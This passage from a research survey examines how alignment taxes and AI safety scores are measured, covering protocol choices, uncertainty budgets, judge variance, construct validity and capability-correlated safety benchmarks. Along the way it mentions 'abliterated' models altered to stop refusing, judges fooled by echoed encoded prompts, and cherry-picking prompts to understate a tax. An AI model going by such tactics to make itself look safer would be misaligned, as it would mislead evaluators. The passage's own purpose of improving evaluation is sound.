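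Researchers can measure an alignment tax in two ways. They can give the same prompt to the model before and after safety training, which shows how much a user of that prompt would lose. They can also find the best prompt for each version, which shows whether the safety-trained model still has the ability. The results can differ, for example if the safety-trained model needs clearer instructions to do equally well, so a paper should state which comparison it reports.

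To avoid choosing a prompt that happens to suit the test questions, evaluators should search for good prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. This makes the results less precise because fewer questions are left for the final test. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for the search and keeping 20–30% for the test. Keeping a quarter doubles the standard error, so a paired standard error of 1 point with all the questions becomes 2 points, which makes a two-point tax hard to detect.

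The guidance also recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, exact code version, prompts, decoding settings, scoring rules and whether the model's safeguards were on. The provider matters because companies can run the same model in different numerical formats or with different length limits. Answers can vary even at temperature zero because providers process many users' requests together. Evaluators should keep complete logs and report the uncertainty of the results.

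The guidance does not cover tests of refusals, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It therefore applies to the capability scores used to calculate an alignment tax, but to few of the safety scores that developers weigh against that tax.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for disclosure. Its system combines information about a benchmark, a model and a test run into one public record, and shows when organizations report different scores for the same model. The minimum fields for repeating an ordinary test are the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. Tests of agents also need the agent software, the evaluation plan and its limits. Evaluators can leave fields blank, and the card flags the missing settings without giving a grade. Filling in all the minimum fields would not guarantee the same result,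 because they leave out the hardware and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices).

### What developers disclose

Current reports fall well short of this minimum. Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum length from 95.6%.

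For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection contained results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. Much of the collection comes from automatic converters and copied leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may appear in the original reports. But someone comparing scores in such a database still cannot tell whether the protocols matched.

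Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

Evaluation software could make uncertainty easier to report. The LM Evaluation Harness prints a standard error by default, but according to *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), only 22.8% of evaluation harnesses support uncertainty estimates. Reports of cost also need a stated protocol. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes three leaderboards from the makers of Aider, a programming assistant, that list costs of $0, $8.46 and $14.41 for the same model on comparable tasks, without explaining how they calculate those costs. An alignment tax expressed in money or computing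 would have the same problem.

### When the standard suits one model better

The main objection to a fixed protocol is that the choice of protocol can favor one model. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B leads GPT-NeoX-20B by 12 points if the harness scores answer text and by 46 points if it scores answer letters. Biderman and colleagues imagine that if scoring letters had become the standard early on, researchers might have concluded that GPT-NeoX's training data was worthless and wasted a lot of time trying to fix the wrong problem.

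A fixed protocol can also hide an alignment tax. Suppose a base model has some scientific knowledge but cannot follow the letter format, and safety training on chat examples happens to teach it the format. Its score rises even if it has lost some of that knowledge. Every laboratory that follows the protocol will find the same gain, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

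Errors in shared software spread the same way. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* describes how the LM Evaluation Harness's code for BBQ relied on a fixed list of answers that mean "unknown". On a dataset with a different layout, the code misclassified more than 8,000 answers without warning. Developers can also train models to suit the evaluation procedure. Biderman and colleagues observed people adjusting their models to the separator characters that one version of the harness used on a public leaderboard.

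Sometimes no procedure is obviously correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares ten models' scores on cybersecurity tests under the original code and under one standardized harness. The published descriptions and released code were sometimes incomplete or inconsistent, so the researchers had to decide between them. They describe their standardized settings as one reasonable choice among several.

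Defenders of a fixed protocol can reply that physical measurements, such as hardness, have the same feature. The Rockwell C test presses a diamond cone into metal with a prescribed force and measures the depth of the remaining dent. The scale starts at 100 and drops by one for every 0.002 mm of depth, so a dent 0.08 mm deep gives 60. The Vickers test uses a diamond pyramid and divides the force by the area of the dent, and the same steel might score about 700. Neither number is the metal's true hardness, because each procedure defines its own quantity. The results are still useful because laboratories follow the same written procedure, check their machines on reference blocks of known hardness, and always name the scale.

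AI evaluators could adopt all three habits. The LM Evaluation Harness already gives each task a version number, which could become part of the score's name. An openly available model with published answers to every question could serve as a reference block. A laboratory would test that model first and investigate any discrepancy before testing its own. Xue and colleagues did an informal version of this check.

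Engineers use different Rockwell hardness scales for different materials, including one with a steel or carbide ball for softer metals. Evaluators could handle bias in a similar way by scoring answer letters and answer text separately and reporting both scores. If safety training lowers both by a similar amount, the format is unlikely to be the cause. If only one score falls, the training may have changed how the model handles that format.

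The reply works only for claims about the procedure itself. Another laboratory can check the claim that a type of training lowered the MMLU score by two points under version 0.4.3 with answer letters. The broader claim that the training made the model less knowledgeable needs evidence that the loss persists under other reasonable procedures.

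## The case for a full uncertainty budget

Neither standard errors nor fixed protocols show how much a result would have changed if the evaluators had made other reasonable choices. Metrologists estimate this with an uncertainty budget, which has separate lines for sampling error and for each choice that could have shifted the result.

The usual method comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, a series of volumes by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organizations. The central volume, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), is meant to have laboratories everywhere state uncertainty in the same way, so that anyone can compare their results. The method also applies beyond instruments. The introductory volume, republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Guide to the expression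 of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), counts processes that are essentially computation as measurements. JCGM's draft volume of examples, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2024), includes greenhouse gas inventories alongside weights and thermometers.

### From a definition to an interval

An uncertainty budget starts with the measurand, which the international vocabulary of metrology defines as the quantity intended to be measured. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one meter long. Its length can be measured to the nearest millimeter without specifying the temperature, but at the nearest micrometer the definition has to include temperature and pressure, because the length depends on them. Similarly, "the MMLU loss caused by safety training" may be a precise enough definition for a loss of 20 points but not for a loss of two, because a different protocol can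 shift a score by more than two points.

Next, the evaluator writes a measurement model, an equation that connects the measurand to everything used to calculate it. For an alignment tax $T$, it could be

$$T=(S_{\text{before}}+C_{\text{before}})-(S_{\text{after}}+C_{\text{after}})$$

where each $S$ is a score and each $C$ is a correction for a known bias. JCGM expects laboratories to correct for every bias they have recognized, if it is large enough to matter, and to include the uncertainty of the correction in the budget. Suppose that people check a sample of a judge's labels and find that the judge overstates the share of safe responses by 3 points, with a standard error of 1 point. The evaluator subtracts 3 points from the safety score and enters 1 point in the budget. Widening the interval to cover the bias would leave it centered on the wrong value.

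Even a correction of zero can be uncertain. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), in its volume on measurement models, gives the example of a metal block whose length is defined at 20 °C. If the laboratory's thermometer reads exactly 20 °C, the temperature correction is zero, but the thermometer may be slightly wrong.

The evaluator then estimates a standard uncertainty for each input, which is its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation uses statistics from repeated observations. For $n$ independent observations with standard deviation $s$, the standard uncertainty of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, the same formula as for the standard error of a test score. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier studies, a manufacturer's specifications or expert judgment. Often this information amounts to a range. If the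 error could lie anywhere between $-a$ and $a$ with equal probability, its variance is

$$u^2=\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}x^2\,dx=\frac{a^2}{3}$$

and the standard uncertainty is $a/\sqrt{3}$. For example, Thellmann and colleagues found that two versions of the LM Evaluation Harness gave length-adjusted scores at most 0.17 points apart. An evaluator who does not know which version produced a similar score could enter $0.17/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.1 points.

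A Type B estimate based on a well-founded range can be more reliable than a Type A estimate from a small number of observations. JCGM calculates that a standard deviation estimated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%, and one from three observations by 52%. The two types differ only in where the estimate comes from, and the evaluator combines them in the same way. The one precaution is to avoid counting an effect twice, for example by adding a Type B line for something that already varied during the repeated observations.

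To combine the inputs, the evaluator needs to know how strongly each one affects the result. The sensitivity coefficient $c_i$ is the change in the result when input $i$ increases by one unit. In an average over ten benchmarks, each score has a coefficient of 0.1, so an uncertainty of 2 points in one score contributes 0.2 points to the average. The combined standard uncertainty $u_c$ follows from

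$$u_c^2=\sum_i c_i^2u_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}c_ic_jr_{ij}u_iu_j$$

where $u_i$ is the standard uncertainty of input $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the errors of two inputs. If the errors are unrelated, the second sum disappears and the contributions add in quadrature: square them, add them and take the square root.

Correlations can greatly change the combined uncertainty. JCGM describes ten resistors connected in series, each calibrated against the same standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Adding these uncertainties in quadrature would give an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total resistance. But if the standard is slightly off, all ten values are off in the same direction, so the correct figure is 1 ohm. An average over ten safety tests has the same problem if one judge grades them all. When one score is subtracted from another, their coefficients have opposite signs,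 so a shared error cancels to the extent that it affects both scores equally. In this case, the formula reduces to the paired standard error.

Finally, the evaluator multiplies the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor $k$ to get an interval. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve and the estimates rest on enough data, $k=2$ gives about 95% coverage and $k=3$ about 99%. The report should define the measurand, state $k$, include the budget, and explain how the evaluator estimated each line.

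One of JCGM's examples is a voltage measurement. Repeated readings give a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts. The manufacturer's specifications allow an error of up to 15 microvolts in either direction, which gives a Type B uncertainty of $15/\sqrt{3}$, or 8.7 microvolts. The combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{12^2+8.7^2}$, or about 15 microvolts, and with $k=2$ the interval extends 30 microvolts to each side.

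### When the definition leaves room

Some uncertainty remains however carefully a laboratory works, because the measurand is not fully defined. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty in its *VIM definitions with informative annotations*. In JCGM's example, a laboratory is asked to measure the thickness of a sheet of metal but not told where on the sheet to measure it. The thickness varies from spot to spot. This variation sets a minimum for the uncertainty, and only a more detailed definition can reduce that minimum.

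An MMLU tax reported without its prompt has the same gap. The evaluator can either specify one prompt, which removes prompt variation from the budget but limits the claim to that prompt, or keep the broader claim and include the variation in the budget. A fixed protocol is therefore compatible with an uncertainty budget, because fixing the protocol is one way to define the measurand.

Metrologists face the same choice when they measure hardness. A laboratory can report the Rockwell C hardness of one point on a piece of steel or the average over several points. According to OIML, "the hardness of the material" is an adequate definition only if the material is nearly uniform.

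### How variance components fill in the budget

For the budget lines on judges and prompts, it is better to vary these settings deliberately and measure the effect. Ranges borrowed from other papers are a weak substitute. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring behavior, provides the statistics for this. It treats a score as one of many that other questions, raters or occasions could have produced, and is used to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source.

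Suppose several judges label the same responses. If one judge marks more responses as unsafe than the others, that difference belongs to the judge component. If one judge is stricter about medical advice and another about weapons, the difference belongs to the interaction between items and judges. Adding items averages out the interaction but doesn't reduce the effect of a judge's overall strictness.

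Messing applies this theory to AI evaluation under the name "total evaluation error". In words, the model is

$$\text{score}=\text{mean}+\text{item}+\text{prompt}+\text{temperature}+\text{judge}+\text{interactions}+\text{residual}+\text{rerun}$$

Each term after the mean is a departure from it. When judges do the scoring, an item is a response together with the request that produced it, and the prompt is the wording of the judge's instructions. The interaction terms cover pairs of settings, such as items and judges. The residual covers more complicated combinations, and the rerun term covers changes when the same model call is repeated. In a test with an answer key, the models being tested take the place of the judges.

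The evaluator first runs a small pilot in which every judge labels every item under every version of the instructions. Software for mixed models then estimates the variance $\sigma^2$ of each term. With these estimates, the evaluator can predict the error of a larger study with $N$ items, $V$ prompts, $M$ judges and $R$ runs of each combination. Leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the average score is

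$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}\times\text{judge}}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NVM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{NVMR}$$

The square root of each term is a standard uncertainty and can go straight into the budget.

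To illustrate the projection with invented numbers, suppose a pilot gives variances, in squared percentage points, of 400 for items, 9 for judges, 225 for the item-by-judge interaction, and 400 for the residual and reruns together, and that prompts make no difference. The table compares the ordinary standard error, which reflects only the variation between items, with the full one. The last column shows how often an ordinary 95% interval would contain the average over all the judges the evaluator might reasonably have used.

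| Items | Judges | Ordinary standard error | Full standard error | Actual coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.2 points | 4.4 points | 85% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 points | 3.2 points | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 16% |
| 100 | 3 | 2.5 points | 3.0 points | 89% |

With one judge, more items make the interval narrower, but its center stays about 3 points from the average over judges, so the interval misses that average more often as the test grows. Here, 300 labels from three judges give as accurate an estimate as 10,000 labels from one.

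### What Messing measured

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judges rated 4,676 of these comparisons under five versions of the instructions. An ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one version of the instructions had reasonable coverage for samples of 100 comparisons, but for samples of 2,000 it contained the average over all judges and versions only 78% of the time. Coverage for intervals from the full model stayed at or above 95%.

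Averaging over judges and instructions also increased agreement with the human votes. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose directly between two answers. This is useful evidence because the variance components were estimated without the human votes.

The safety results come from AILuminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons, which also funded Messing's work. Four models answered 36 of its prompts, and three judges labeled 141 of the responses. The judges considered 94% of them safe, and most of the variation came from the remaining borderline cases. These were the main contributions to the variance of the average score:

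| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Interaction of judge and instructions | 12.4% |

Changing the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, because the effect differed from judge to judge and mostly averaged out. The three sources that involve judges made up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Ordinary standard errors omit the variance from judges and instructions, which is why they were 53–70% too small in the safety and political ideology tests.

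These shares suggest where to spend money. For the 141 items, Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five versions and eight runs of each combination would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

MMLU gave almost the opposite result. With 200 questions, four prompts and three tested models, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and all the prompt terms together made up 2.7%. The share for prompts was small partly because the sample of questions was small, and prompts can still matter for an alignment tax. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.4 points if an evaluator treats this range as the limits of a Type B estimate. On the full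 MMLU, with its 14,042 questions, the sampling error of a single score near 85% is only about 0.3 points.

The result also depends on which prompts count as reasonable. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding the prompt is easy to defend, but an evaluator who uses the 2.7% in a budget also adopts that decision.

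A pilot can improve a study with a fixed budget. On MMLU, Messing started with 30 questions, added the other 170, and then spent the remaining calls on more prompts. With larger budgets, this design had about half the error of one that used all 200 questions with a single prompt. The advantage appears only when there are no more questions to add, which is common with small safety tests.

Messing treats the software that runs an AI agent as part of the prompt. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also included the choice of tasks and software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The interaction between model and software had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is larger than many reported alignment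 taxes. A before-and-after comparison would have less of this error if the two versions of the model respond similarly to the software.

The variance components also show how much a developer could gain by trying many settings and reporting the best result. With 27 independent tries, the expected gain is about two standard deviations of the error. On the Chatbot Arena data, Messing estimates a gain of 56 points on the site's rating scale with one judge and one set of instructions, and 32 points when the score is an average over three judges and five sets of instructions. Someone could choose among prompts in the same way to report a small alignment tax.

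The statistical model has no term for a judge's bias toward one tested model over another. If safety training teaches a model to refuse in a style that one judge scores especially highly, that judge will overstate the improvement, and the projected error will not reflect this. The AILuminate items are also less independent than their number suggests, because the 141 responses answer only 36 prompts. A prompt that is hard for all four models affects several items at once, much as a difficult reading passage affects every question about it, so the estimate for items may be too small.

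### Support from measurement institutes

Several measurement institutes have begun to work on AI. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national metrology institute NIST, has called for a science of AI measurement. The statistical model in NIST's AI 800-3 separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers, which would supply two lines of an uncertainty budget. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a meeting on AI metrics that Britain's National Physical Laboratory held in October 2025. In the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, AI safety researchers from many countries also called for better metrology to make measurements of AI risk precise and repeatable.

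In other fields, testing laboratories need such budgets to be recognized as competent. OIML notes that standards such as ISO/IEC 17025 require them to evaluate uncertainty and identify its main sources. If laboratories leave out an important source, their intervals can be so narrow that their results appear to disagree when they don't.

### Settings that nobody drew at random

Critics can object that the statistics assume random draws, but evaluators choose their settings. A laboratory picks a judge because it is cheap or accurate, so a standard deviation from three hand-picked judges does not describe any real population.

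JCGM allows a probability to express a degree of belief as well as a frequency. A fixed error does not vary when the laboratory repeats the measurement, but a distribution can still describe what someone knows about roughly how large it could be. The relevant uncertainty is then about what another competent evaluator would have found.

Messing's model treats items and prompts as random draws, but temperatures and judges as deliberate choices. Even so, its intervals include uncertainty from changing the judges, so they are too wide for a reader who cares only about the judges in the study. In simulations, they contained the average for a fixed panel of judges 99–100% of the time.

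This answers the objection in principle, but in practice someone has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and the excluded MMLU prompt shows how much can depend on that decision. Small panels make the problem worse, because by JCGM's figures a standard deviation from three judges would be uncertain by about half its value even if the judges were a random sample. A budget should therefore name the set of judges and prompts it covers, and an evaluator with only three judges should present the budget line for judges as a rough estimate.

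### Labels and quantities

Another objection is that "harmful" is a category, like a color, and has no magnitude. The OIML vocabulary calls such a category a nominal property and states that measurement does not apply to it. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the Guide does not explain how to evaluate the uncertainty of a category.

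Much of this objection disappears for a safety score, because the score is based on a count of labels. The vocabulary's definition of measurement includes counting, and the share of responses labeled "harmful" is a number with a variance. The objection still applies to the label on a single response. Bilson and colleagues propose describing such a label by a probability for each category, and illustrate the method with earth observation and medical diagnosis. In a safety test, the method might give each of 100 borderline responses an 80% probability of being harmful. The expected number of harmful responses is then 80, with a standard deviation of 4 if the errors are independent. The uncertainty is much larger if the errors all come from one misunderstanding of the rules.

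Metrologists have not agreed on whether to call this work measurement. When JCGM (2021) asked its member organizations whether the definition of measurement should include nominal properties, some held strong views on each side, and the committee postponed the change. A later draft of the vocabulary (JCGM, 2023) covers these properties in a separate chapter and uses the word "examination" instead, though the name matters less to AI evaluators than the method.

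The vocabulary raises a more serious difficulty for alignment taxes. It classifies Rockwell C hardness, the model for a fixed protocol, as an ordinal quantity. Ordinal values can be ranked, but the differences between them have no physical meaning, and an alignment tax is a difference. The tax is still valid as a count, since a loss of two percentage points on 1,000 questions means 20 fewer correct answers. But a fall from 90% to 88% may not represent the same loss of ability as a fall from 60% to 58%. Likewise, when ratings from 1 to 5 are averaged, the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. A budget can give the uncertainty of the count, but it can't establish that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability.

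### Measuring without a reference standard

OIML describes measurement as a comparison with a standard. Laboratories can check their scales against a standard weight, but they have no model with a known amount of safety to check a safety benchmark against.

Metrology has methods for measuring quantities that lack their own standard. The OIML vocabulary describes how to find the volume of water that a pipette delivers by weighing the water and correcting for its density at that temperature. This requires an accurate scale but no standard volume. A written procedure can also define the quantity, as it does for hardness, and a benchmark with an answer key fits this pattern fairly well. For safety labels, evaluators can have people label a sample, use the results to correct the judge, and add the disagreement between people to the uncertainty budget. Laboratories can also test the same model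 and compare their results, as metrologists do in inter-laboratory trials.

None of this reveals an error that everyone shares. If all three judges overlook the same kind of dangerous advice, they will agree, and the budget will show a small uncertainty around a score that is too high. JCGM acknowledges that a budget cannot include an effect that nobody has recognized. Messing similarly notes that variance components can estimate the judges' reliability, but checking whether the judges are correct requires outside evidence. That evidence also has to cover the choice of questions. In Messing's example, a toxicity test with no coded hate speech can give a precise score and still miss part of what people mean by toxicity.

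## The case that different benchmarks do not measure the same thing

Messing's toxicity example illustrates weak construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the concept the benchmark's makers want to measure. Some researchers consider a lack of it a more basic problem than missing error bars. Suppose one paper reports that a training method raised safety by 10 ± 2 points, measured by counting refusals, and another reports the same gain, measured by counting responses without usable harmful detail. A response that doesn't refuse but offers only harmless background information would fail the first test and pass the second. For this reason, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers in their survey between papers whose protocols differed enough to change the quantity being estimated.

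### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term such as "demeaning text". The systematized concept is an explicit definition, which might list the social groups it covers and the patterns that count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The measurement instrument is the practical procedure, including the annotators or judge, their instructions and the scoring rule, and the measurement is the number this procedure produces.

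The scheme separates disputes about whether a definition captures what people care about from disputes about whether the instrument fits the definition. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. For example, crowdworkers for two popular tests of stereotyping had to rely on their own understanding of a stereotype, and could disagree about whether a true generalization counts. If two such tests give different scores, it is hard to tell whether the definitions differ or one of the instruments is faulty.

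Recommended checks include convergent validity (whether scores agree with scores from other tests of the same concept), discriminant validity (whether they differ from scores on tests of other concepts) and predictive validity (whether they predict related outcomes outside the test).

Benchmark papers often lack the definition that these checks need. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmark articles by 29 experts. The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted one. Alignment benchmarks often had contested targets, such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.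 These percentages are rough, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them assessed.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much safety results depend on the benchmark used. They chose five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, and so appear to share a definition of harm. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer (the judge model and its instructions, scale and threshold), then applied every scorer to every prompt set, giving 25 combinations.

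The 13 open models were four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models (modified to stop them refusing) and six models fine-tuned by third parties, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers labeled the same answers, so differences between scorers on the same prompts can't come from randomness in the models' answers.

| Scorer | What makes a response unsafe | Result on the benchmark's own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
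|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 97% | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It is a specific, convincing non-refusal | 21% | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 57% | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for help that violates policy | average of 2.5 out of 5 | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 20% | about 12% |

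The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed, compared with 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, because scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models and the p-value was 0.05. The experiment can't show which part of a scorer matters most, because the judge model, instructions and threshold all changed together.

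How a benchmark's makers chose its prompts seems to affect how much scorers disagree. HarmEval's makers used a toxicity filter that favored offensive wording, and its prompts produced the most disagreement, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points. StrongREJECT's prompts, which ask for specific facts that a judge can check, produced the least, at 10.7 points. JailbreakBench's scorer was the most stable across prompt sets. Its strict rule may explain this, though a scorer that flags few responses also can't vary as much.

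If the scorers differed only in strictness, they would rank the models in the same order, and evaluators might be able to convert one score into another. The rankings, which exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it labeled almost everything unsafe, were more consistent at the extremes than in the middle. Gemma-2-9B-IT stayed among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. Models fine-tuned for a profession changed rank the most. A finance model from WiroAI moved across nine rank positions, while the medical model Meditron3 and another finance model, Llama-Finance-8B, each moved across six.

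Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared two average rank correlations. The first measures how closely different benchmarks agree when they rank the models on the same harm, and the second measures how closely one benchmark's rankings agree across different harms. If the categories are meaningful, the first should be higher.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
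|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first four categories pass before rounding, but three of them do so by less than 0.01, which means little with 13 models. The gaps in the last three rows are much larger, perhaps because the scorers judged harm differently. Some of the prompts they disagreed on asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches could expose private information, and one scorer counted a general explanation as harmful while another did not. Scorers also disagreed about responses that refused and then discussed the topic. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the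 analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched the categories by name, and categories with the same name may contain different prompts.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks of the same capability ranked the models consistently, but benchmarks of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same kind. Whether two benchmarks both used a judge model was a better predictor of their agreement than whether they claimed to measure the same concept. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also cite a study by David Gringras that found almost no consistency between safety benchmarks.

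### Safety scores that track capability

A safety benchmark can also fail by measuring general ability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this using 26 chat models. They combined 12 capability tests into the single weighted score that best separated the models, which captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

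The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores on such benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Correlations were negative for resistance to jailbreaks (−0.28 to −0.43) and for tests of hazardous knowledge (−0.81 to −0.88), where a higher score means that the model knows less.

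The correlation also differed between the two halves of BBQ: it was −0.37 for questions whose text leaves the answer open and 0.77 for questions whose text settles it. Desai and colleagues later found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. When asked whether John or Maria is strong, a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it failed to detect that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

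Weighing an alignment tax against a gain in safety is a problem if the safety score partly measures capability, as TruthfulQA scores seem to, because the same ability then affects both the tax and the gain.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, since more capable models may really be better at recognizing a moral problem. The correlation also comes from comparing models of very different sizes. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that the "capability" extracted from a set of benchmarks is often a stand-in for model size. Safety training leaves a model's size unchanged, so these correlations can't show how two scores will change when one model is trained further. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, for example, the IFEval score fell while the GPQA score rose.

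In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench's prompts but less safe on a set from BeaverTails. Llama Guard, a model trained to label unsafe content, judged the responses to both sets, so the opposite results came from the difference in prompts.

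### When a damaged model looks safer

Many safety tests record only whether harm occurred, so a model can pass because it is unable to do anything. Tang, Zhang and colleagues show this with AI agents that operate a phone in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026). They collected 700 moments at which the next tap could be harmful, such as when a payment request appears, and classified the agents' actions as safe, unsafe or useless.

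AutoGLM 9B took an unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10.4%, so a test that counts only harm would rank AutoGLM as safer. But AutoGLM chose the safe action in just 19.0% of cases, compared with 62.0% for Gemini, and did nothing useful in the remaining 71.5%. AutoGLM might become more dangerous if its developers improved its ability to operate a phone.

The same problem appears with recent models. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a test of coding agents that control physical devices, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state in 72% of episodes at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. It never refused at either setting, so the lower figure does not indicate greater caution.

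Judges can make the same mistake with text. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge that checked for non-compliance and counted a response as a refusal when the model had only repeated an encoded prompt.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to give one-word or one-letter answers sometimes kept doing so on the safety prompts. Asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, one model replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labeled the response unsafe. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that Llama Guard judged 73% of degenerate responses (such as a single repeated word) unsafe, compared with 16% of other responses. For one fine-tuned Llama model tested without an attack, the unsafe rate fell from 19% to 0.5% once degenerate responses no longer counted as unsafe.

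An invented example shows how the choice of judge can distort a measured trade-off between safety and capability. A model complies with 60 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 40. Faulty safety training then turns a random half of its responses into gibberish and changes nothing else, so the model now complies with 30 requests, refuses 20 and answers 50 with gibberish. Under a judge that counts only compliance as unsafe, the safety score would rise from 40% to 70%. Under a judge that also flags 73% of gibberish as unsafe, it would fall from 40% to 33.5%. The model's capability scores would also drop, so a paper using the first judge could mistake damage to the model for capability lost in exchange for safety.

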